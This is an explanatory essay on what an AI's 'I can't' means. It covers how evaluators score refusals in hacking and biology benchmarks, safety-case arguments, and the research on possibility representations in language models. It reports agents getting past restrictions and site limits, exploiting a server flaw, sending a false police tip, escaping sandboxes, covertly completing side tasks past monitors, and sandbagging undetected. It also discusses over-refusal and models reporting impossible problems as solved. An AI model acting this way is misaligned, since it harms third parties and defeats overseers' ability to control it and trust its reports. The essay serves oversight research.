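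Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's paired prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence on those models is the 19 inability claims reported by Li and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, made 7 of them, while GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 in their standard modes made one each. The newer models may have largely stopped claiming inability, or they may just refuse without claiming it when a request is plainly harmful. Asking them to draw a cat and then a bomb would be an easy first test.

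## How does the ambiguity mislead people who ask what an agent believes is possible?

Even a true "I can't" can mislead an overseer, who may think an act is impossible when it is only forbidden. Such mistakes affect safety test scores and developers' arguments for releasing a model.

### Four steps in a choice

Suppose the manager asks the office agent to get the payroll figures to the outside accountant by noon. In a simple model of choice, an action first has to come to the agent's mind. The agent then judges whether the action is feasible and whether it is permitted. Finally it ranks the actions that are left and takes the best one. An action can drop out at any of these steps:

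- **Coming to mind:** The agent could put the file in a shared folder that the accountant can open, but it never thinks of this.
- **Feasibility:** It thinks of phoning the accountant and reading out the figures, but it has no phone line.
- **Permission:** It could email the file, but company policy forbids that.
- **Ranking:** It could ask the finance director for an exemption, but it would rather not bother the director.

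The agent then tells the manager, "I can't get the figures there by noon." This sentence covers four routes that the agent isn't taking, each for a different reason.

An overseer who asks what the agent believes is possible is asking only about feasibility. By that standard, emailing the file and asking the director are both possible, and phoning isn't. The agent has no opinion about the shared folder until someone mentions it. If the overseer asks, "Could you use the shared folder?", the agent may truthfully say yes, but the overseer won't learn whether it would have thought of the folder on its own.

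An agent's *option set* is the set of actions it treats as open to it when it decides. If an agent rules out forbidden actions before deciding, sending the email isn't in its option set, even if the agent would call it feasible when asked. Real systems also may not follow these steps in order. A model that has learned to answer certain requests with "I can't" may never have considered whether they were feasible, in which case the overseer is looking for a judgment that the model didn't make.

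### How much an overseer learns from "I can't"

How well "I can't" indicates inability depends on how often the agent says it about tasks it can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent can do half of 200 harmless tasks and half of 200 sensitive ones. It says "can't" for 95% of the tasks it is unable to do. Among the tasks it can do, it says "can't" for 10% of the harmless ones and 80% of the sensitive ones.

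| | Harmless tasks | Sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Says "can't" and is unable | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Says "can't" but is able | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total "can't" replies | 105 | 175 |
| Probability that "can't" means inability | 95/105 ≈ 0.90 | 95/175 ≈ 0.54 |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(unable | "can't") = P("can't" | unable) P(unable) / [P("can't" | unable) P(unable) + P("can't" | able) P(able)]

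Before the agent replies, the overseer puts the probability that it is unable to do the task at 0.50. If the agent says "can't" about a harmless task, that probability rises to 0.90. For a sensitive task, it rises only to 0.54, so the overseer learns almost nothing. Overseers who worry about dangerous abilities mostly ask about sensitive tasks, where "can't" is least informative.

The 10% and 80% figures are made up, but a gap of some kind is realistic. When Anthropic gave Claude 3 Sonnet paired prompts, an unpleasant subject was often enough to change the model's answer from "can" to "can't".

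The result also depends on how capable the agent is. If it could do 90% of the sensitive tasks and kept the same habits of speech, the probability that "can't" means inability would fall to about 0.12. An overseer who learned to trust the phrase from a weak model would therefore mistake many of a strong model's refusals for inability.

### Two opposite errors

An overseer who mistakes "won't" for "can't" underestimates what the agent can do. Suppose the office agent declines to email the payroll file because of the policy, and the manager concludes that it can't send email. The manager so sees no danger in letting it keep access to the payroll folder. Then someone posing as the finance director tells the agent that the policy no longer applies, and the agent sends the file.

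Mistaking "can't" for "won't" has the opposite effect, because it credits the agent with restraint it may not have. This time the agent has no mail tool, but the manager thinks it is following the policy and trusts it with more confidential files. When the IT department installs a mail tool, the agent starts emailing those files out.

A real case comes close to the second story. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of a single model that the company released with two levels of safeguards. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests.) In some scenarios, the model could do what was asked only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running. It tried to break out and failed.

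An evaluator who counted only escapes would have found none, and might have praised the model for staying inside. Anthropic sensibly counted attempts. In separate testing by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in a sandbox and used it to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it is what one would expect if the model had stayed inside before because it lacked the means to escape rather than out of restraint.

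### Scoring a refusal in a test of dangerous capability

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) shows how easily a test can underrate a model. The researchers gave AI agents 39 hacking challenges from a benchmark called Cybench, each of which requires breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string of text. Most models tried every challenge three times, for 117 runs each, and the researchers scored a refusal as a failure.

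Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so it scored 0%. The researchers attribute this score to a policy filter and warn that it isn't evidence of zero capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and scored 9.4%, far below Terra and Luna, smaller models in the same family.

The published counts make it possible to score the same runs in two other ways, by leaving refusals out or by treating them as successes:

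| Model | Refused runs | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0% | No score | 100% |

The order of the three GPT-5.6 models reverses when refusals are excluded. Sol comes last when refusals count as failures, but it solved all 11 runs that it didn't refuse. Anyone who used the published success rates to decide which of these models needed the strictest safeguards would probably pick the wrong one.

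Scoring refusals as failures gives a floor for what a model would have solved if it had tried every run, and scoring them as successes gives a ceiling. For Luna the two are less than nine points apart. For Fable 5 they are 0% and 100%, so the test doesn't measure its hacking skill at all. Fable 5 scored 88.4% on a defensive test in which agents used a company's logs to investigate break-ins. That suggests it knows a good deal about attacks, though investigating an attack isn't the same as carrying one out.

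*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biological risk, leaves refusals out, which looks like a fair compromise. It also counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider. This distinction is useful because a provider's filter can stop a request regardless of what the agent would have chosen.

But the runs that remain may not be typical. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes this problem in language models that grade other texts. One grader declined to grade a quarter of the items in a task, while another declined none when given identical prompts. The missing grades are "not missing at random", since something about those items caused the refusals. Sol's perfect record on 11 runs might likewise mean only that it refused the harder challenges. Because of this problem, *JudgeSense* also reports worst-case bounds, but warns that they are wide where refusals are common.

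A simpler remedy is to rerun the task. *PentestEval* (2025), another hacking benchmark, did this whenever a model refused on safety grounds, and didn't count the refusal as a failure. This worked because only 6 of 648 runs in the stages that produce attack code ended in refusal. Rerunning would hardly have helped with Fable 5, which had already refused every challenge three times.

All of these methods treat skill and willingness as parts of one score. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures what a model knows about a hazardous subject, how well it resists requests for help, and how harmful its answers are when it gives any. A model may know dangerous facts but refuse to share them, or it may refuse nearly every request but give usable help when it does answer. The three measures also have different units, so *FUSE* doesn't add them up.

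### When a program decides what counts as a refusal

All of these methods need a way to recognize refusals, and phrase-matching can confuse refusals with reports of inability. The detector that Kassianik and colleagues used looks for words of apology, inability or policy in messages without a tool call, so it could easily count an honest "I'm sorry, I was unable to find the flag" as a refusal.

Some of Terra's 39 refusals may be of this kind, and if so, its 98.7% is too high. The figures for Sol and Fable 5 are more reliable. Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run and Fable 5 made none, so in most runs they can't have tried for long, if at all.

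A language model can judge responses more intelligently than a list of phrases can, but it still follows the definition it is given. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of safety in less common languages, used GPT-4o-mini to judge refusals. The instructions put responses that say they "cannot or will not help" into a single category. This works for counting how often users get no answer, but not for measuring how often the tested model could have given one.

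Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, were well aware of the different meanings. They studied how often models refuse harmless tasks when told to answer as a particular kind of person, and they listed five reasons for refusing:

- The model can't complete the task, as in a reply that "it's impossible to definitively say" whether a text is offensive.
- It can't adopt the persona, because an AI has no opinions.
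- It refuses in general terms, such as "I can't assist with this request".
- It finds the content inappropriate.
- It needs more context.

They then counted refusals of every kind with one phrase-matching tool. When 16 open models rated the offensiveness of texts, the average "false refusal" rate was 14.7%, and Llama 2 13B's was 87.4%. Whether a remark is offensive often depends on who said it to whom, so a model that asks for context may be right that it can't judge without it. The tool would still count that response as a false refusal.

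Programs can also make the opposite mistake and record a refusal as incompetence. If a grading program expects a number and receives an apologetic refusal, it may log a formatting error. Developers would then see a formatting problem "that does not exist", as *JudgeSense* points out.

### Safety arguments that depend on the difference

Developers also need to know whether a system can't or won't when they argue that it is safe to release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described how they could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Three of their types of argument are relevant here:

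- An *inability* argument holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision.
- A *control* argument holds that it couldn't do so given the monitoring and restrictions around it.
- A *trustworthiness* argument holds that it could but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

Clymer and colleagues set a demanding standard for showing that an AI system is unable to cause a given harm. A red team, a group of experts playing the attacker, first works out how the system could cause the harm. The team then designs simpler tasks that the system would have to master before it could carry out those plans. The system must fail these tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, for example on demonstrations by people. The training guards against mistaking refusal for inability, since a model that merely declines a task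 should stop declining once it has trained on enough examples of doing it.

A trustworthiness argument needs nearly the opposite evidence. The system has to behave well in situations where it could do harm, because good behavior proves little when the system has no means of doing harm. For example, an office agent's spotless record from before it had a mail tool is no evidence of how it will use one. Clymer and colleagues discuss this as part of a wider problem called distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of the tests.

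They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as systems grew stronger. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise predicted that inability arguments would eventually fail for advanced systems. In 2026, developers still use inability arguments, but combine them with the other types.

Anthropic claims that its recent models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning skill at acting without being noticed. This is a claim about inability, and *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, calls it the most important claim in the report. A separate claim, that the expected harm from known misbehavior is low, is about what the models are likely to do.

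Results from a test called LinuxArena cast doubt on the inability claim. In the test, an agent does ordinary work on a computer while secretly trying to complete a harmful side task, and another model monitors it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task unnoticed in up to 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off, and in 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, reached 15% in both settings, but against the weaker monitor the company used at the time.

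Anthropic concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker than before, partly because it now has the stronger monitor. That defense is reasonable, but Clymer and colleagues would call it a control argument. The model's covert skills have grown, and the company is relying more on monitoring.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that covert skills rose again with the next release and that Anthropic again judged its argument to be intact. Thezvi broadly agrees, but worries about updating the case one model at a time. If each increase is small enough to dismiss, a developer could keep making an inability argument long after it stopped being believable.

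Arguments that a model is trustworthy can also depend on what it is unable to do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 pairs an assessment of the model's behavior with a claim of "inability to undermine the alignment assessment". The second claim is necessary because evidence of good behavior is weak if the model is able to fake it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why such a claim may not last. Astra deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do, but leave open whether it would do this without being told to.

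### Do competent evaluators rely on what a model says?

One could object that the ambiguity matters little, because no competent evaluator relies on a model's own account of what it can do. The 2026 system cards mostly support this. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. For several tests of biological and chemical risk, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals were likely to lower the scores.

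OpenAI handles refusals differently. According to a passage from the Astra card, quoted in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, the company uses probes to identify refusals in its tests of biological and chemical capability, then counts them as successes to get a cautious upper limit. Neither company measures capability by asking the model what it can do.

Still, refusals affect the results. Anthropic's helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company believes this didn't significantly change its conclusions. Some of the scores for OpenAI's Astra were well above those of earlier models, and the company attributes this mostly to safety training. Astra refused more often, and each refusal counted as a success. A cautious model therefore looks weak or strong depending on whether evaluators score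 refusals as failures or successes.

Evaluators also have to rule out deliberate underperformance, which no rule for scoring refusals will catch. In an audit it calls lightweight, Anthropic had a grader model check 800 transcripts from its biological and hacking tests for signs of this, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Reading transcripts works best when a model's words or actions reveal the intent, but Astra underperformed without being detected, which suggests that they may not.

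The objection is therefore largely right about direct questions, and about laboratories that can remove a model's safeguards. But many overseers can't remove them. The manager in the payroll office can't get a helpful-only version of the agent to find out whether it could leak the file. Even Kassianik and colleagues, who are professional evaluators, tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's commercial interface, and on the hacking challenges they got only refusals, 117 in total.

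## Do AI agents themselves keep the forbidden apart from the impossible?

An agent may reject an action because it judges the action impossible or because it judges it forbidden. In the four-step model of choice, these are separate judgments, but people in a hurry tend to confuse them. Language models contain internal information that distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, though nobody seems to have tested how that information classifies forbidden acts. When carrying out tasks, some agents make a different mistake from hurried people and treat a restriction as another obstacle to get around.

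### What people call impossible when they are in a hurry

Suppose a man's car breaks down on the way to the airport. He could hail a taxi or sneak onto a train without a ticket, but he can't turn the car into a plane. Anyone who thinks for a moment will agree that sneaking onto the train is possible, though wrong.

The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) studied what people say when they don't have that moment to think. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, they described people with everyday problems and asked participants whether various responses were possible. Some responses were ordinary, and others were improbable, irrational, immoral or physically impossible. Some participants had to answer within about a second and a half, while others had to wait at least that long.

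The hurried participants mistakenly called both immoral acts and irrational acts impossible more often than the others did. Phillips and Cushman concluded that people's default sense of what is possible leaves out many bad options, and that people correct it when they stop to think.

Such a default would save effort. Nobody can examine every action open to them, so it makes sense to start with those that are likely and worthwhile, as Phillips, Adam Morris and Cushman argued in *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019). For example, the idea of stealing a courier's van never occurs to a payroll clerk who has to get figures to an accountant by noon.

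Children seem to start with a cruder version of the same habit. Shtulman and Phillips (2018) asked children and adults what could happen and what would be all right, and found that younger children tended to confuse the two questions. On this view, adults learn to separate "could" from "should" but slip back into confusing them when they have to answer fast.

One other explanation for the result of the hurried test is that participants understood "possible" differently under pressure. People say "that's not possible" to turn down a request, so a hurried participant might take the question to be about what is acceptable. In that case, time pressure changed how participants understood the word without changing their beliefs about the world.

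Another possible explanation is that a fast "no" expressed only disapproval. This fits the immoral acts well, and the irrational ones too, since people also disapprove of foolishness. Hurried participants may also reject whatever is unusual, and most people seldom see anyone do something badly wrong. To rule out rarity as the explanation, a study has to compare immoral acts with innocent ones that are equally rare.

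These readings predict different behavior. If theft isn't among the options the clerk considers, the clerk won't steal the van unless someone suggests it. If the clerk only disapproves of theft, the clerk may already be considering it and, if desperate, could go through with it. On any of the readings, though, a hurried "impossible" is poor evidence of what someone would believe on reflection.

### How a language model represents impossible events

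A language model doesn't have a reaction time that psychologists can squeeze in quite the same way, but researchers can look at its internal activity. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, did this for sentences about four kinds of event:

- A *probable* event is possible and common, such as chilling a drink with ice.
- An *improbable* event is possible but uncommon, such as chilling a drink with snow.
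- An *impossible* event breaks a law of nature, such as chilling a drink with fire.
- An *inconceivable* event makes no sense in any world, such as chilling a drink with yesterday.

The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that separate these categories. They began with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as where someone bakes a cake. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activity at the final full stop, by which point the model has read everything. This activity is a long list of numbers. For each pair, they subtracted one list from the other, and then they averaged the differences over all *n* pairs:

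*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*rᵢ*⁺ − *rᵢ*⁻)

Here *rᵢ*⁺ is the activity for the sentence from one category (say, probable), and *rᵢ*⁻ is the activity for its partner from the other (impossible). The subtraction removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the cake, and the averaging removes the peculiarities of individual pairs. The result is a direction *v* from impossible to probable.

To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each number in a sentence's activity by the matching number in *v* and added the results. They took the sentence with the higher total to be the more probable. Suppose the activity had only two numbers and *v* was (2, −1). If "Someone cleaned a car" produced (3, 1) and "Someone cleaned a cloud" produced (1, 2), their totals would be 5 and 0, so the method would correctly choose the car.

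A direction like this might pick up something narrower than impossibility. The researchers found it using sentences about physically impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer. They therefore tested it on sentences from other studies, some of which described biologically impossible events, such as a person about to be born with two wings.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), the directions distinguished every pair of categories in the new sentences at least as accurately as the model's sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far more accurately. They were also more accurate than randomly chosen directions. The results were weaker in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better for telling which of two sentences was probable and which was inconceivable.

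Lepori and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. It first learned to distinguish inconceivable events from all others, then probable events from impossible and improbable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones. Young children find this last distinction hard too, and it is the one an agent needs when every ordinary way of doing a task has failed.

### How well the directions match human judgment

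The labels in these tests came from experts, but ordinary people don't always agree about what is possible. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted a statistical model to people's answers using each sentence's position along three of their directions, leaving out the sentence they wanted to predict. For comparison, they made the same prediction from sentence probability alone.

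These are some of their examples, using the activity of a model called Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
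| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability vary little, from 57% for the cloud to 70% for the car. The predictions from the directions fall when people's confidence falls, although 25% is much too high for someone staying awake for five years. The researchers picked these six examples as illustrations, but the directions also did better than the alternatives across the full sets of sentences. They also helped to predict which events people would disagree about.

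It is less clear what the directions measure. Positions along the direction from improbable to probable closely followed people's ratings of how likely an event was. The direction separating impossible from inconceivable correlated with how easy a sentence was to imagine. But the direction separating improbable from impossible was related to several things, including likelihood, imaginability and whether the sentence was grammatical, so it is not obvious what the network uses to make that distinction.

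### Why the same models can rank impossible events as likelier

Another study, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. A model passed if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability.

The researchers made the pairs harder by using a topic-related word in the impossible sentence. In an easy pair, a doctor or a stamp discovers the cure for a disease. The doctor is typical and related to the topic, while the stamp is neither. In a hard pair, the subject is a guest or a medication. A guest could discover a cure but has little to do with disease, whereas a medication is related to disease but can't discover anything.

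On the hardest English comparison, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, which is chance or worse. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggested that language models may rely on what is typical and on topic rather than on knowledge of how the world works.

Both findings can be right, because they concern different quantities. The probability of a sentence combines the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

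P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × ...

Many things besides possibility affect these numbers. "Medication" often appears near "cure" and "disease", which raises its probability whether or not a medication can discover anything. The model may well detect that the sentence is absurd, but the association between these words can have a larger effect on the probability.

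Both studies used sentences from a 2021 experiment on human readers, in which impossible sentences contain words that fit the topic and possible ones contain words that don't. When Lepori and colleagues looked only at these misleading pairs, their directions still did at least as well as sentence probability. This counts against the idea that the models can draw only on topic and habit.

The studies use "impossible" differently, however. In Michaelov and colleagues' sentences, something lifeless does what only a living thing can do, such as a stamp discovering a cure. Lepori and colleagues call that inconceivable, and keep "impossible" for events that break a law of nature. The poor rankings therefore don't show how well the models would rank events of that second kind, such as fire chilling a drink.

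A direction could also track impossibility without affecting what the model writes, because models don't necessarily use all the information that researchers can extract from them. Lepori and colleagues give preliminary evidence that these directions do have an effect, since pushing models' activity along them changed what the models wrote. But neither study tested an agent choosing what to do, and neither covered the much stronger models of 2026.

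### The missing category

Neither study includes forbidden actions as a category, and no published study of language models appears to have added one to this kind of comparison. The four categories range from commonplace to nonsensical, and forbidden acts can fall into more than one of them. For example, parking in a disabled bay without a permit is probable and robbing a bank with a banana is improbable, but both are illegal.

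If a model represents a forbidden act as just as possible as an equally common legal one, that would suggest it keeps rules and possibility apart. It might instead represent forbidden acts as closer to impossible, as people do when hurried. Assistant training gives some reason to expect this, because it teaches models to answer many forbidden requests with "I can't". But the training could change what a model says without changing how it represents events, so it would be worth running the experiment on the same model before and after that training.

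Even this would cover only part of what an agent has to judge. The sentences in these studies are about "someone", and the impossible ones are impossible because of physics, biology or meaning. The office agent has to judge what its own tools can do and what its employer's policy allows. A model could tell impossible acts from forbidden ones in the studies' sentences and still be confused about its own tools and the policy.

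### Agents that meet a restriction

Most evidence about agents comes from incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company didn't intend. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a restriction, and getting around limits on a web tool. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

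According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behavior as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases differ a good deal, though, in what stood in the way:

| What the model did | What stood in the way |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation | The university's public tool returned an error |
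| An unreleased model submitted a real government form | Its practice copy failed to load, or it closed the copy by accident |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times | An instruction told it to stop before the final submission |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the police | Its instructions barred some steps, such as logging in, but not submitting forms |
| Claude Mythos 5 reached public data without paying | The data was available only for a fee |
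| Several models got around a limit on their web tool | Anthropic had set the limit partly for security |

Some of these workarounds fit neither of the two obvious explanations. One is that the agent treated a prohibition as a technical obstacle and never considered whether it had permission. The other is that it understood the prohibition and overrode it.

Haiku 4.5 was explicitly told not to submit a form, but it did so repeatedly. It seems to have expected another confirmation page. If so, it accepted the rule but was wrong about which click would break it. The repeated submissions make this a little harder to believe, unless they came from separate runs, because the first should have shown the model that there was no further page.

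The false tip doesn't fit either. Haiku 4.5 was working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a page about an unsolved homicide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the text it submitted included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department took the matter more seriously than Anthropic did. No instruction forbade submitting a form, though a sensible person would know not to send the police invented evidence. The model seems to have missed that detectives would receive its example as a real statement.

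The unpaid data is the most likely example of an agent treating a prohibition as an obstacle. A fee is a rule about who may have the data, but an agent encounters it as a page that doesn't provide the data. Mythos 5 found another way to get it. The action would look the same if Mythos 5 never considered whether this was allowed, decided that data so easy to reach was open to everyone, or concluded that it wasn't allowed and went ahead anyway.

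Unlike the earlier cases, the server error really was a technical obstacle. It was reasonable to look for another way to finish the calculation, as an engineer would. The agent went wrong by using a flaw in someone else's server, which requires the owner's permission. An agent can therefore be right that an obstacle is merely technical and still do something forbidden to get around it.

Software makes these judgments harder because programmers often enforce rules by building barriers and don't always give the reason. A web tool that rejects a long address may have a bug, or someone may have limited it to block attacks. Web standards include separate error codes for "forbidden" and "not found", but they let a site answer "not found" to hide a page it won't show. An agent that gets this answer faces the same ambiguity as a user who reads "I can't help with that".

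### When people tell the agent "you can't"

The people who write an agent's instructions can add to the confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet.

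The testers had described a limit and were relying on it to serve as a rule. The description turned out to be false, and it included no instruction to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the terms used here, they should state the boundary in the normative sense and also try to make it true in the physical sense.

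Bad wording doesn't fully excuse the models. They came across evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread it, which the company calls biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. An agent that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation hasn't knowingly overridden a rule about real systems. But if it keeps that belief because the belief lets it carry on, it becomes hard to tell confusion from defiance.

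A false statement about internet access doesn't explain every case either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Going beyond the intended scope doesn't always mean breaking a stated rule, so the count doesn't measure defiance.

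The October report lists cases that Anthropic noticed because a model did something, but there is no matching list of times a model met a restriction and stopped. The severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from work unrelated to hacking tests, and found only the four incidents it already knew about.

### Why an agent might keep going

Impossible tasks seem to bring out this behavior. Anthropic warns that agents will often look for other ways to complete a challenge when its target is offline or the task can't be done. It tells testers to check that each challenge is solvable. Many of the October cases also began with tasks that were unclear or impossible. An agent that reported "I can't" at that point would be using the words literally and would cause no harm.

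Training may teach an agent not to distinguish the forbidden from the impossible. Developers train agents on large numbers of practice tasks and reward success. If a task is broken so that only cheating can complete it, the agent earns its reward by getting around whatever is in the way, whether that is a bug or a rule. In an April 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its practice environments for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

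To see how much this matters, the company trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Training can evidently make an agent much more likely to cross a boundary. The experiment measured only behavior, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped noticing prohibitions or stopped caring about them.

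Asking the agent won't settle the matter. Anthropic cautions that a model's own explanations aren't a reliable guide to its motives, according to a Russian news story, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). To investigate the hacking incidents, the company is rerunning its models with small changes to the situation and examining their internal activity. The same approach would suit the case of the unpaid data. If Mythos 5 stopped once its instructions said the fee was a condition of use, it had probably mistaken a rule for an obstacle. If it carried on, confusion would be a much weaker excuse.

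## Which questions and tests tell the senses apart?

An overseer who hears "I can't" can ask the system what it means, compare its responses to similar requests, change its circumstances, or train it to try. Each test gives stronger evidence than the one before but takes more effort, and training also requires access to the model's parameters.

### Asking which sense is meant

When the payroll agent says "I can't do that", it is better for the manager to ask about each obstacle separately than to ask "Are you able to?", because "able" is as ambiguous as "can". The manager could ask "Do you have a working mail tool?", "Do you know which file I mean?" and "Does a rule forbid sending it?" A missing tool points to the physical sense, an unclear file to the epistemic sense and a rule to the normative sense. If the agent reports no obstacle, it may have decided not to send the file. Separate questions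 also keep the agent from naming only one obstacle when there are two.

The manager should ask whether the task is possible before asking the agent to do it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than it could bear. When asked for a full answer, three models accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond collapse and reported the problem as solved, although they had calculated the limit precisely in separate questions. When asked only about feasibility, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design, including ones they had accepted in full answers, and rejected no sound ones. So a model's attempt at a task is poor evidence that it would call the task possible if asked.

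Asking a model why it refused fails when the model doesn't know the reason. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a supplied text and introduced a flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. Models had to answer or choose a code for the flaw. With a single text, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right code in 73% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, the best result from any model was 47.4%. GPT-4o missed very few of the flaws in single texts, but its accuracy at naming them was only 54.1%.

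If an agent refuses without giving a reason, a follow-up question will probably produce one, but that reason may have played no part in the refusal.

### Can a model predict what it can do?

Even an honest "I can't" may be mistaken. To find out how well models know their own abilities, researchers ask them to estimate their chance of success at a task and then have them attempt it. Two measures are useful here:

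overconfidence = average predicted chance of success − actual success rate

AUROC = P(prediction for a success > prediction for a failure)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success got a higher prediction than every failure. A model can do well on overconfidence and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. For example, a model that succeeds at half its tasks and always predicts 50% has no overconfidence but can't tell which tasks it will manage.

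Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to make such predictions for 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

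The results were worse on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software problems that required changes to several files. Before each attempt, a separate agent running the same model could read the code but not run it, and estimated the chance of success:

| Model | Average prediction | Actual success | Overconfidence | AUROC |
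|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 77 points | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 37 points | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so its predictions may have been no better than guesses.

The models mostly erred by being overconfident. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of predictions for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks gave less than 30%. So on ordinary programming tasks, models are much less likely to underestimate their abilities with a mistaken "I can't" than to overestimate them. But these tasks were harmless, and models have falsely denied abilities on sensitive subjects.

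Doubts that arise during a task are not much more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to complete. If the payroll agent says halfway through a job that it can't finish, the manager might reasonably tell it to keep going.

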